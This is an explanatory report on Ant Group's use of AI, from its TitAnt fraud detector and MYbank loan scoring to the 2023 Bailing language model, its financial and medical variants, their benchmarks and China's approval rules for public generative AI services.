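# Ant Group's move into large language models and the 2023 launch of Bailing

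## What did Ant Group use AI for before language models?

Ant Group is a Chinese financial technology company based in Hangzhou. It operates Alipay, the country's largest digital payment service, and was called Ant Financial until 2020. Alipay began in 2004 as an escrow service for online shopping that held the buyer's money until the sale went through, so strangers could trade without trusting each other. Ant's predecessor separated from the e-commerce group Alibaba in 2011, but Alibaba owned about a third of Ant in 2020, according to KrASIA's *How AI and vast data support Ant Group’s financial empire*. By then Alipay had more than a billion annual users and 80 million merchants. It handled 118 trillion yuan of payments in mainland China in the year to June 2020, according to Ant Group's *Letter from Chairman* and the share prospectus it introduces.

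Lending had meanwhile become Ant's largest source of revenue. Ant mostly found and assessed borrowers for other lenders. Partner institutions and investors who had bought the loans as securities held about 98% of the roughly 2.15 trillion yuan of credit on its platform. One partner was MYbank, an online bank without branches that Ant founded with other private firms in 2015. Ant held 30% of it.

Regulators halted Ant's share listing on 3 November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant Group's *Suspension of the H Share Listing* (2020) cites a regulatory interview with the company's controller and top executives, and recent changes in financial technology rules. Chen (2023) reported in *Ant Group will buy back shares to ease investor pressure* that the central bank then ordered Ant to fold its financial units into a holding company, and that the overhaul ended in July 2023 with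 a fine of 7.12 billion yuan. Ant was then valued at about $78.5 billion, down from $280 billion in 2020, and its co-founder Jack Ma no longer controlled it. But its annual research budget had doubled since 2019 to 20.5 billion yuan, and it was already developing a language model.

### Stopping fraud: TitAnt and AlphaRisk

Fraud detection was an early use of machine learning at Ant, since nobody can check hundreds of millions of people's transfers by hand. *TitAnt* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Ant researchers including Jun Zhou and Yuan Qi, describes in detail a system then in live use. The system had to detect, while a transfer was still under way, whether the recipient was cheating the sender. This was hard because fraud is rare, so there were few examples to learn from, and those examples arrived late because Ant learned of a fraud only when a victim reported it.

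The system started from 52 features that Ant's staff had designed by hand, such as the user's age and gender and the city from which the transfer came. These described individual users and transfers. Cao and colleagues found that about 70% of fraudsters had cheated more than once, so the system also used records of who had paid whom. It built a network from 90 days of transfers, with a point for every user and an arrow from each sender to each recipient. Victims of the same fraudster are only two steps apart in this network, even if they have never dealt with each other.

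A network of that size must be compressed before an ordinary classifier can use it. Ant did this with an existing algorithm called DeepWalk. The program takes 100 random walks from each user, each 50 steps long, moving to a neighbouring user at every step. It then treats each walk as a sentence and each user as a word, and applies word2vec, a method from language research that assigns similar numbers to words that occur in similar surroundings. This produces 32 numbers for each user that summarise their position in the network. This step uses no fraud labels, so the rarity of fraud does not distort it.

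Ant then fed the 52 features and the network numbers into a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. Boosting builds many such trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Ant used 400 trees, each three questions deep, and trained them on 14 days of transfers labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. It retrained the model daily and deployed the new version the next day. When a user sent money, a server looked up the stored numbers and calculated a probability of fraud within tens of milliseconds at most. If the transfer looked fraudulent, Alipay interrupted it and notified the sender.

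How well did it work? Simple accuracy would be a poor measure, since a program that approved every transfer would almost always be right and would catch nobody. Cao and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged transfers that really are fraud) with recall (R, the share of all frauds that the program flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score stays low if either part is low. With a precision of 90% and a recall of 10%, F1 is only 18%.

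In one test, Cao and colleagues used the transfers of 10 April 2017, training the trees on the 14 days before and building the network from the 90 days before that. The trees scored 56.80% with the 52 hand-made features alone and 61.43% with the network numbers added. They did not publish the precision and recall behind these scores. If precision and recall were equal, the higher score would mean that the system caught about 61 of every 100 frauds and that about 39 of every 100 alarms were false.

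Over the seven test days, the network added between 1.4 and 5.9 percentage points. The choice of classifier mattered more. On 10 April, the better of two rule-based methods scored 44.56% with the same 52 features, and a method that looks for unusual transfers scored 10.30%, presumably because most unusual transfers are legitimate. These tests used past records from a single week and did not measure how much money the live system saved.

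Ant used AI to manage risk through an engine called AlphaRisk. ITU's *AlphaRisk* (2019), the abstract of a talk, lists four modules: Perception, which gathers information about customers; AI Detect, which assesses risk; Auto Pilot, which switches between modes of response; and Evolution, which automates model building. Alipay (2020) announced an enhanced version that could respond to a newly detected risk within a second and adjust its risk profiles within a day. Ant also supplied its risk technology to other companies, including the Philippine mobile wallet GCash.

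Alipay said it lost less than 64 cents to fraud for every $10 million of payments. The 2019 abstract had given a looser ceiling of 0.01 basis points, or $10 per $10 million. Both figures are upper limits, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement. It is also unclear what Alipay counted as a loss. Its refund scheme covers unauthorised use of an account, but TitAnt was also meant to catch payments that victims sent to fraudsters themselves, and a rate that excluded those would be much lower. We treat the figure as a company's claim about a loosely defined quantity, though even a rate many times higher would be small.

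### Deciding who gets a loan

MYbank used similar techniques to lend to very small businesses, many of them shops on Alibaba's sites. It called its model "3-1-0". The numbers stand for three minutes to complete an application, one second for approval, and zero human involvement, according to *MYBank’s gender-driven approach to lending*, a case study by IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. The program drew on more than 3,000 variables, including a shop's monthly sales and its repayment record. Fortune's *Jack Ma’s Online Bank Is Leading a Quiet Revolution in Chinese Lending* (2019) gave the example of a fall in customers' payments at a retailer's main store, which could be an early sign of trouble. Ant's software also set credit limits and interest rates automatically, according to KrASIA.

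Automation was attractive largely because it cut costs. MYbank's president, Jin Xiaolong, told Fortune that the bank spent about 3 yuan to process a loan, compared with 2,000 yuan at traditional lenders. Many of MYbank's loans were for only a few thousand yuan and would have been unprofitable at the traditional processing cost. Borrowers gained access to credit, but at interest rates of 10% to 17% a year, well above the average bank rate of 4.35%.

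MYbank reported a default rate of about 1%, but its loans were small and often very short, so the low rate alone does not show that the scoring was good. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), provides a better test. It followed repayments until August 2018 on 1.8 million one-year loans that MYbank had made between March and August 2017. Almost all the borrowers were firms with annual sales below 1 million yuan, and only about 7.5% had ever borrowed from a traditional bank.

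The researchers compared a scorecard, the standard tool in banking, with a random forest. A scorecard gives points for each characteristic of the borrower and adds them up. In the random forest, 500 decision trees each vote on whether the borrower will default. The researchers also compared two sets of data. One held 32 traditional variables, such as home ownership, the age of the firm and past borrowing from MYbank. The other added 44 variables from Ant and Alibaba, such as payment activity, customer ratings, and a score for the borrower's importance in the network of payments and social contacts. They fitted the models to 771,596 loans and tested them on 1,053,748 others.

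They measured performance by the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Scorecard | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 32 traditional variables | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| All 76 variables | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Changing the model added about 0.08 and changing the data about 0.04, so in this sample the method contributed more than Ant's private data. Huang and colleagues caution that their relative contributions may differ elsewhere. If a lender accepted only applicants with a predicted default risk below 10%, switching from the traditional approach (scorecard, traditional data) to the full approach would have lowered its share of bad loans by 1.05 percentage points.

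Two further results bear on whether such scoring is reliable. In November 2017 China's central bank proposed tighter rules on asset management, which squeezed credit to small firms. The gap in AUC between the full approach and the traditional one widened from 0.11 before the announcement to 0.14 after it. Among the few borrowers who had a bank credit history, a random forest without that history had an AUC of 0.83, almost the same as one that used only that history (0.84). This suggests that Ant's records could stand in for a bank credit history for the great majority of borrowers, who had none.

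These results call for some caution because the sample contains only loans that MYbank had approved, so it cannot show how either model would have treated rejected applicants. Huang and colleagues note that banks may also use judgement and local knowledge that no dataset captures, and that banks have more experience with secured loans. The data are confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Huang and colleagues also state that neither Ant nor its employees influenced the conclusions, which is hard to take quite literally because one of them, Zhenhua Li, worked for Ant as executive dean of its research institute. We still find the main result plausible because the comparison is simple and the differences are large relative to the statistical error.

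### How a language model differs

Each of the systems above estimates a number for one narrow purpose, such as the probability that a transfer is fraudulent or that a borrower will default. A language model instead produces text. Software first splits the existing text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, building an answer one token at a time.

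The model acquires this ability in pretraining. Developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.7 for a probability of 50%. The text itself supplies the right answers, so developers don't have to wait for people to label examples, whereas Ant had to wait for fraud reports. The word2vec step inside TitAnt learned in a loosely similar way, from which users appeared near each other. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet good at following instructions.

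Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on examples from one field or task, such as insurance questions paired with good answers. Many developers then also train the model using human feedback. In a common version, people choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. This rewards answers that people prefer, which are not always true, and a false answer about finance can lose someone a lot of money.

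Large models take a lot of computation to run, and one way to reduce it is a mixture-of-experts design. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 4 per token, the other 60 are not used for that token. This reduces calculation but not storage, because the computer must still hold all 64 experts in memory.

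Ant's experience with computing systems could probably help it build language models. TitAnt ran on MaxCompute, a platform for storing and processing data, and on KunPeng, which Ant had built to split training across many machines and to recover when one of them failed. Those are also central problems in training a language model, but on a much larger scale. Cao and colleagues needed 20 machines for about an hour and a half to run DeepWalk on some 8 million transfers, while pretraining a large language model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Whether Ant reused either system for its language models is unclear, and the engineers who knew how to build them may have been more useful than the software. The TitAnt team alone worked in AI departments in Hangzhou, Beijing, Seattle and Singapore.

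Ant's financial data are only partly useful for training a language model. Payment records are tables of numbers, which were excellent for training decision trees but are poor for teaching a model to write. Text is more useful. Ant sold the products of about 170 asset managers and 90 insurers, which gave it good access to product documents and customers' questions, subject to privacy rules.

Ant could not turn its trained predictors into language models. A boosted tree cannot generate text, and the 32 numbers that TitAnt assigned to a user have no meaning outside the network that produced them. Ant could still use such predictors as separate tools alongside a language model. But it could not use its fraud reports and loan defaults to check whether a paragraph of investment advice was accurate. It would need new tests and people qualified to judge the answers.

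## What did Ant announce in September 2023, and what was Bailing?

Ant started building a language model for finance at the end of 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 21 June 2023, it publicly confirmed for the first time that it was developing a large language model. Business Recorder's *Ant Group confirms it is working on own AI large language model* (2023) reports that a spokesperson gave the model's internal name as Zhenyi but did not say when Ant would unveil it. State-run research institutes had reported in May that other Chinese organisations had already launched 79 such models.

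On 8 September Ant presented a large language model (LLM) at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology and finance event in Shanghai. In its press release, Ant Group (2023) called the model simply its "financial LLM". Ant had fine-tuned it from a general-purpose model of its own, which it did not name in the release. The company also showed two applications of the financial model, Zhixiaobao 2.0 for consumers and Zhixiaozhu 1.0 for finance professionals, both still in closed tests.

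On 6 November Ant announced that the government had cleared it to offer the public products built on a general model called Bailing, according to Caixin Global's *China Clears Ant to Roll Out AI Services* (2023). This is the earliest dated public use of the name that is easy to find, though there may be an earlier one. The South China Morning Post's *Ant Group gets green light from Beijing to release new AI products* then reported that Bailing had powered the financial model shown in September, which the article called AntFinGLM. So Ant apparently named the general model publicly about two months after presenting a product built on it. In a later press release, published in ANSA's *Ant Group launches AI powered mobile app Zhixiaobao at 2024 Inclusion Conference* (2024), Ant said only that it had unveiled Bailing in 2023.

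### The training data

Ant's chief executive, Eric Jing, said at the conference that the company built foundation models and then made industry-specific models from them, as Peng (2023), in *Ant Group pivots on self-developed LLMs*, reported. For the financial model, Ant Group listed three bodies of data:

- more than 1,000 billion tokens of general text
- hundreds of billions of tokens from Chinese financial documents
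- more than 600,000 instructions from over 300 real uses in the industry

An instruction is an example of a request, normally paired with a good answer. Ant's figures work out to about 2,000 instructions per use. If the instructions averaged 500 tokens each, including answers, they would total 0.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the general text. So they could teach the model what kind of answer each task needed, but most of its financial knowledge had to come from the documents.

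Ant used the word "fine-tuned" loosely. Developers usually call training on hundreds of billions of tokens continued pretraining, because it repeats the original training method on new text. The amounts were large for the time. *ChatGLM* (2024) reports that GLM-130B, a leading Chinese-English model of 2022, was trained on 400 billion tokens in total. But Ant's press release did not include the parameter count of either model or the source of the documents, and a token count is weak evidence of quality.

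### How AntGLM-10B worked

Ant's researchers published more detail about a general model called AntGLM-10B. In *From Beginner to Expert*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used it as the base for a medical model. AntGLM-10B follows the General Language Model (GLM) design, which Du, Qian and colleagues introduced in *GLM*.

GLM learns by filling in blanks. Take the sentence "The bank approved the loan after checking the shop's sales." The training program might remove "approved the loan" and "sales" and leave a marker in each gap. The model reads what remains and writes the missing pieces one token at a time. The penalty is the same −log p as in ordinary pretraining, but it applies only to the removed tokens:

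loss = −Σ log p(removed token | remaining text, removed tokens already filled in)

The model reads the remaining text in both directions, so the words "after checking" can help it fill the gap before them. When it writes, it can use only the remaining text and what it has already written. The program shuffles the order of the gaps so that the model learns how they relate to each other. Each token also has two position numbers, one for the gap's location in the text and one for the token's place within the gap.

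Answering a question is a special case in which the question is the remaining text and the answer is one long gap at the end. GPT-style models read in one direction, so they interpret each word of the question using only the words before it. *GLM-130B* (2022) describes this as the main difference between the two designs.

AntGLM-10B has 48 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, which means that each layer represents a token by 4,096 numbers. These two figures are enough to check its size. In a standard layer, the attention part, which lets tokens draw on one another, has four square tables of parameters with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The rest of the layer has two tables that are each four times as large. That makes 4 + 8 = 12 times the hidden size squared:

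12 × 48 × 4,096² ≈ 9.66 billion

The model also stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, would add 0.2 billion parameters and bring the total to about 9.9 billion, which fits the "10B" in the name. The model's 64 attention heads do not affect the total, because they share the same 4,096 numbers.

Ant did not choose these dimensions independently, as THUDM, a research group at Tsinghua University, lists the same number of layers, hidden size and number of heads for its open model GLM-10B-Chinese. The group first released an open 10-billion-parameter GLM in 2021. Ant may have trained its version from scratch or started from Tsinghua's parameters, and the dimensions are consistent with either. Wenhui Daily's *“考霸”现身，会否搅动金融业“一池春水”* (2023) described the financial model as purely self-developed. If that model came from the same line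 as AntGLM, the description could be true of its training but not of its underlying design.

### Were Zhenyi, AntGLM and Bailing the same model?

The link between Bailing and the financial model is fairly well supported, because the South China Morning Post stated it directly, though only after the event.

The evidence linking Bailing to AntGLM is circumstantial. The name AntFinGLM contains "GLM". According to the financial news site 鉅亨網, Xu Peng, the Ant vice-president in charge of Bailing, said in September that Ant's base language model had a "Prefix" structure unlike ChatGPT's. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the same term for GLM, because the model reads the opening text, or prefix, in both directions before generating the rest. AntGLM and the Bailing of 2023 therefore probably belonged to the same line of models. AntGLM-10B may have been an early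 or small version of Bailing, but no known source says so.

No comparable evidence links Zhenyi to either of them. It may have been a working name for Bailing, which would fit the timing, but it could also have been the financial model or a project that Ant dropped.

Ant was still using the name Bailing in 2025, when it described its Ling models as "also known as BaiLing" (Ant Group, 2025). But in *Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, the page for a 2026 model, Ant Group calls that model the first finance-enhanced one in the Ling family. Ant evidently does not count its 2023 financial model, even though that model reportedly ran on Bailing. The 2023 models and the later ones may be related mostly by name.

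### The hardware claims

Ant said that its general model used a mixed cluster supporting up to 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Vice-president Wang Xiaohang also spoke of computing power "at a level of 10,000 GPUs", as the reporter Ann Cao (2023), in *Chinese fintech giant Ant Group unveils own AI large language model*, noted. Neither statement means that Ant trained one model on 10,000 chips at once. The only efficiency figure it gave was for a thousand GPUs, on which it reported a "model FLOPs utilization" of 40%. This measure compares the calculation that the model strictly needs with what the chips could do in theory:

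utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

Real systems fall well short of 100% because chips spend time moving data and waiting for each other. Mixing different chips can make this worse, since every chip must usually finish its share of a step before the next begins. Ant did not say whether the thousand GPUs were all the same kind.

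An illustration shows what 40% would allow. Suppose that a model has 10 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens. (Ant did not publish these as the figures for Bailing.) Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations

Nvidia's A100 chip can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would do about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and finish in about 480,000 seconds, or 5.6 days.

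Training can take much longer than this kind of calculation suggests. *CodeFuse-13B* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an Ant coding model with 13 billion parameters and about a trillion tokens of training data. The team used 512 A100s, each running at 180 trillion operations per second. The formula gives about 10 days, but the training took about 40. Interruptions, repeated passes over the data and recalculation to save memory could each explain part of the gap.

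The 40% itself is believable. Li and colleagues processed about 2,000 tokens per second per GPU when they trained AntGLM-10B further on 32 A100s. That is 120 trillion useful operations per second on each GPU, or 38% of its peak. Sustaining that rate on a thousand chips is harder, but the CodeFuse team reported 56% of peak on 512.

Ant's other speed claims are difficult to assess because it did not identify the benchmark it used. It said that its training from human feedback ran 3.59 times as fast as an "existing industry benchmark", and that its model generated text about twice as fast. Gains of that size were possible. *A Comprehensive Survey of Accelerated Generation Techniques in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method called Lookahead, which retrieves several likely continuations and has the model check them in parallel. Lookahead made AntGLM-10B about five times as fast, at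 263 tokens per second.

### Fin-Eval and the professional exams

Ant's main evidence that the financial model worked was its own test, Fin-Eval. The test had more than 20,000 items covering 28 tasks in five areas: cognition, generation, domain knowledge, financial logic, and safety and compliance. Ant used it that summer in a contest that drew 4,728 teams, according to AntTech's *AFAC2023 Financial Intelligence Challenge Highlights and the Release of the Fin‑Eval Dataset* (2023). Ant made the test public with the September launch.

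Ant said that its model beat general-purpose models in all five areas. It also claimed to beat the "industry average" on tasks such as extracting opinions from research, recognising what a customer wants and reasoning about financial events. In the Chinese press, Wenhui Daily and 金 (2023), in *外滩大会助力上海建设具有全球竞争力的金融科技中心*, both made the stronger claim that the model had reached the level of industry experts on these three tasks. Ant's press release gave no scores and did not name the models used for comparison, so it supports neither claim very well.

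Training on so much Chinese financial text very likely helped the model answer Chinese financial questions, but it is unclear how much. Ant wrote the test and drew partly on its own business data, so its model may have trained on similar material. Ant published the test, so other developers could at least try it.

The public version later changed. SourcePulse's *financial_evaluation_dataset* describes Fin-Eva 1.0 as a release of about 13,000 single-choice questions, with 8,445 from Ant and 4,661 from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. FinEval, a separate academic benchmark on which only GPT-4 averaged close to 70%, also has exactly 4,661 questions, so the university probably contributed it to the joint release. Single-choice questions are easy to mark, but they cannot test whether a model can write sound financial advice.

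By the end of August, the financial model had also passed tests made of questions from four Chinese professional exams, for securities staff, insurance staff, physicians and pharmacists, though the newspapers did not report its scores. Passing such tests is weaker evidence of ability for a language model than for a person, because the model may have seen the same or very similar questions in training. Ant certainly had such material, since Li and colleagues trained their medical model on about 150,000 examples from Chinese physician, pharmacist and veterinary exams. It is unknown whether the financial model was also trained on them.

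### Rival models and CodeFuse

Wenhui Daily reported competing financial models at Ant's conference from Du Xiaoman, Hundsun, Tonghuashun, Haitong Securities and DataGrand. Du Xiaoman, a finance company linked to the search firm Baidu, had released its Xuanyuan model in May, and more than a hundred financial institutions had applied to use it. The newspaper cited a count of 116 Chinese models with more than a billion parameters, about 18 of them for finance.

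金 reported that Zhixiaobao 2.0 was China's first application built on a financial language model. That is doubtful, because 鉅亨網 reported that Hundsun had released its LightGPT model and several products using large-model technology in June.

On the same day, Ant opened CodeFuse, its coding model, to outside developers. Di and colleagues tracked its progress on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The score is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes the supplied tests.

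| Date in 2023 | Model | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.3 billion parameters | 11.58% |
| April | 6.5 billion | 20.46% |
| May | 13 billion, base model | 32.93% |
| June | 13 billion, fine-tuned | 37.10% |
| September | 34 billion, built on Code Llama | 74.40% |

Ant open-sourced the last two. The 34-billion-parameter model scored twice as high as the other and, according to Di and colleagues, beat GPT-4, but Ant had made it by fine-tuning Code Llama, a model from the American company Meta. The 13-billion-parameter model is a better guide to what Ant could train by itself. In Python it scored slightly higher than Meta's 13-billion Code Llama (36.00%) and StarCoder (33.57%), an open model of similar size, but lower than three models specialised in Python, which scored from 43.30% to 61.64%. StarCoder did better than Ant's model in Java and much better in C++, with 31.55% against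 19.51%.

This was respectable work for 2023, and CodeFuse is better documented than the financial model. Di and colleagues explain, for instance, how they filtered about 200 terabytes of raw data down to 1.6. CodeFuse-13B predicts the next token in the GPT style, while Bailing seems to have used the other design, so we can infer little about Bailing from CodeFuse's success. But it shows that by mid-2023 Ant could train a model of this size from scratch on hundreds of chips and recover from hardware failures.

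### What the government cleared

Ant could not release its models to the public without complying with new rules on generative AI. Seven Chinese government bodies had issued the rules on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, about three weeks before the conference. The rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so Ant could continue its closed tests.

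Article 17 also requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, called these the core regulatory requirements for such products.

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes two separate filings. For the algorithm filing, a company submits a description of its service and its own assessment of the algorithm's safety, and it may do so up to ten working days after the service starts. The filing for large models comes before launch. The provincial internet regulator passes the application to the national one, which publishes the model's name and a number if it approves. Both procedures are called "filing" in Chinese, but the one for large models works much like a licence. GDN Online's *Ant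 Group wins approval to release AI products to Chinese public* notes that companies need clearance before they release AI products to the public.

Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* lists Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime among the companies in the first batch of approvals. Ant was not in that batch. Ant's affiliate Alibaba opened its Tongyi Qianwen model to the public on 13 September after receiving approval, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). Ant's announcement came nearly eight weeks later.

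The November clearance meant that Ant had met the regulator's conditions for offering Bailing to the public. It did not confirm Ant's Fin-Eval results or certify that the model gave good financial advice. The regulator's public list gives only the model's name, the company, the region and the registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). The regulator does not publish the security assessment there.

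Clearance also became common. The total had reached 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to TechNode's *China approves 346 generative AI services under national registration scheme* (2025). By January 2026, Beijing alone had more than 200 registered models, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Ant needed clearance because it had said that Zhixiaobao 2.0 would open to users only after regulatory approval, but it gave no release dates for any product when it announced the clearance.

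## How were the first models used in finance and medicine?

Ant built two financial assistants on its new model and was testing both by September 2023. Its researchers also trained a medical model that year and published the results. A consumer medical service followed in 2024.

### Two assistants for finance

Zhixiaobao 2.0 was for customers. According to Ant Group, it could analyse markets, review a customer's investments, suggest how to divide money among assets, and explain investing to beginners. TelecomTV's *Ant Group's AI efforts build on its fintech heritage* (2023) adds that it could compare insurance products and draw up family insurance plans.

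Zhixiaozhu 1.0 was for customer service staff, investment advisers and insurance claims specialists. It could extract facts from documents, draft text, help analyse investments, identify possible sales and operate financial tools. It could also help claims staff verify claims.

Ant reported that Zhixiaobao recognised what a user wanted in financial requests with 95% accuracy. A customer who writes "my fund has dropped 8%" may want an explanation, a review of the whole portfolio, or a way to sell. The software has to work out which before it can fetch the right data. If each message carried an independent 5% risk of error, the chance of interpreting ten messages in a row correctly would be:

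0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Real conversations probably went better than this, because errors tend to occur mostly on unclear requests, which customers can rephrase. But the figure does not measure the quality of the advice. Ant also said that Zhixiaobao's market analysis matched the average professional's, but did not describe a test.

By September 2023, Zhixiaobao 2.0 had been in closed tests for about six months, so testing began only about three months after the project started. Wang Xiaohang, who led the work on the financial model, told the conference that Ant's "entire financial business has quickly switched to the LLM paradigm". This claim was premature because both assistants were still in closed tests.

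TelecomTV reported that Ant expected approval for its financial assistant, Zhixiaobao 2.0, by the end of 2023. Bailing was cleared in November, but it is unclear when the assistant opened to everyone. In September 2024 Ant released a mobile app called Zhixiaobao, but Ant Group (2024) describes it as a "life assistant" for tasks such as ordering meals and hailing taxis. By 2024 Ant had a separate financial assistant, Maxiaocai, which seems to have taken over Zhixiaobao's original role. Zhixiaozhu served finance professionals, so it may never have had a public launch.

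Wang argued that finance needed a special model because general models were hard to apply to a specific industry. He said finance required language ability, knowledge of the field, professional expertise and security. Ant published no scores for the financial model that would test his claim, but its medical researchers compared their model with general ones.

### How Ant trained AntGLM-Med-10B

Li and colleagues made AntGLM-Med-10B by training AntGLM-10B, a general Ant model, in three stages.

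The first stage continued the original fill-in-the-blank training on about 15.4 billion tokens of medical text. Nearly all of it came from some 150,000 books and from articles, including abstracts from PubMed, a search engine for medical papers. The rest came from medical questions and answers, exam questions, and a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. The team rewrote the graph and the exam questions as ordinary sentences. At the speed they reported on 32 chips, one pass over all this text would have taken about 2.8 days:

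15.4 × 10⁹ tokens / (32 × 2,000 tokens per second) ≈ 240,000 seconds

In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on about 632,000 examples of medical tasks. The largest sets were 200,000 questions and answers based on Chinese Wikipedia, 194,455 multiple-choice questions, and the Chinese professional exams. Only 17,604 examples, under 3%, came from what the paper calls "the realistic environment".

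The third stage adapted the model to multiple-choice questions. One method, called LoRA, leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them:

new table = original table + B × A

Each of AntGLM-10B's square tables holds about 16.8 million parameters. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many as the table they correct.

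For their main result, Li and colleagues used a variant called C-Poly, which learns some corrections for all tasks together and others for each task separately, so training on one exam can help with another. They trained it on 500 questions from each of three medical datasets, and it scored 80.6%, compared with 78.8% for LoRA trained on one dataset.

### Verification-of-Choice

Both scores come from PubMedQA, a test in which a model must answer a question about a research abstract with yes, no or maybe. Li and colleagues proposed a method of prompting models to answer such questions, called Verification-of-Choice.

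Their example asks whether death rates within 30 days of admission are enough to judge hospitals. The abstract reports that 30-day figures were extremely good at separating the best and worst fifths of hospitals as measured between 31 and 180 days or over the full 180. The method has three steps:

1. The model writes a case for every answer. For "yes", it argues that 180-day figures add little. For "no", it argues that some conditions have longer-term effects. For "maybe", it argues that the answer depends on the condition.
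2. The model compares the three cases with the abstract and looks for inconsistencies. It judges the case for "yes" to be complete and consistent with the study.
3. The model answers "yes".

The cases for "no" and "maybe" sound reasonable, but they rely more on general medical sense than on the study's findings. Writing them out makes this easier to notice.

Li and colleagues used the method to write answers for about 61,000 PubMedQA questions that experts had not labelled, then added those answers to the training data. With LoRA, the model scored 87.6% when trained on these answers and 86.6% when trained on answers written without the method. When they trained all the parameters, the scores were 88.2% and 87.8%. On 500 questions, those gains amount to five and two more correct answers. Either gain could easily be chance, so the paper's claim that the method "significantly enhances" reasoning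 has little support.

All four of these scores are well above the paper's main result of 80.6%, and the paper does not explain why. The input in these runs may have included each study's written conclusion, which would almost reveal the answer.

### How good was 80.6%?

Li and colleagues listed their result alongside published scores for other models, including these:

| Model | Parameters | PubMedQA accuracy |
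|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | not given | 81.8% |
| Palmyra-Med | 40 billion | 81.1% |
| AntGLM-Med | 10 billion | 80.6% |
| GPT-4-base | not given | 80.4% |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 79.0% |
| Codex | 175 billion | 78.2% |
| Human performance | – | 78.0% |
| Galactica | 120 billion | 77.6% |

The order means little. With 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is

√(0.806 × 0.194 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

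so the usual 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. Every score in the table is within that margin of Ant's. It is still impressive that a model with 10 billion parameters performed about as well as models many times larger, though the comparison is not quite fair. Flan-PaLM and Codex saw only a few example questions, while Ant had trained its model for this kind of test.

AntGLM-10B scored 57.2% before any medical training, so the three stages together added 23.4 points, or 117 questions. "Yes" is the right answer to 55.2% of PubMedQA's expert-labelled questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done nearly as well as the model did before that training. Part of the gain may have come from learning how to take the test. Li and colleagues report that accuracy rose at every stage, but they give only the first and last scores in the text. They also did not try skipping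 a stage, which would have helped to show how much of the gain came from medical knowledge and how much from practice with the format.

PubMedQA is a poor guide to how well a model would advise patients. The test supplies the relevant evidence and a well-formed question, while a patient may leave out the most important symptom. PubMedQA does not test whether the model asks for missing information, recognises an emergency or explains a risk clearly. Its abstracts are also in English, while patients using Ant's services would mostly write in Chinese. The team assembled a Chinese test set of more than 1,000 exam questions, but the paper gives no results for it. The paper also does not mention any hospital, health authority or patient using the model, so AntGLM-Med-10B is best treated as a research result.

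### Were general models unsuitable?

The medical results support half of Wang's argument. Specialised training made a small model far better at a specialised task, and a small model is much cheaper to run for a company with a billion users. But GPT-4-base, a general model, did as well as Ant's, and Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, was only 2.4 points behind. GPT-4 also led the academic FinEval benchmark in finance. A large enough general model could evidently acquire much of the knowledge that Wang said was missing.

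His point about security is probably stronger, but it is harder to test because none of these benchmarks measures it. A financial assistant needs today's prices, the customer's holdings, and rules about which products it may recommend to whom. General models do not have these by default and fine-tuning does not supply them, so they have to come from the software around the model. Wang described an "architecture" that combined language models with Ant's knowledge and services, which supports the case for a specialised system more than the case for a specialised model.

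Ant's later choices fit this reading. FutureCIO's *Ant Group upgrades AI solutions in healthcare* reports that by 2025 Ant offered hospitals a healthcare model built on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's general models as well as Bailing.

### The financial model of 2026

Ant still specialises its models for finance. In September 2026 it released Ling-3.0-flash-Fin at the Bund conference, having trained the general Ling-3.0-flash further on financial data. The model has 124 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. It therefore needs about half as much computation per token as AntGLM-10B, though it has 12 times as many parameters.

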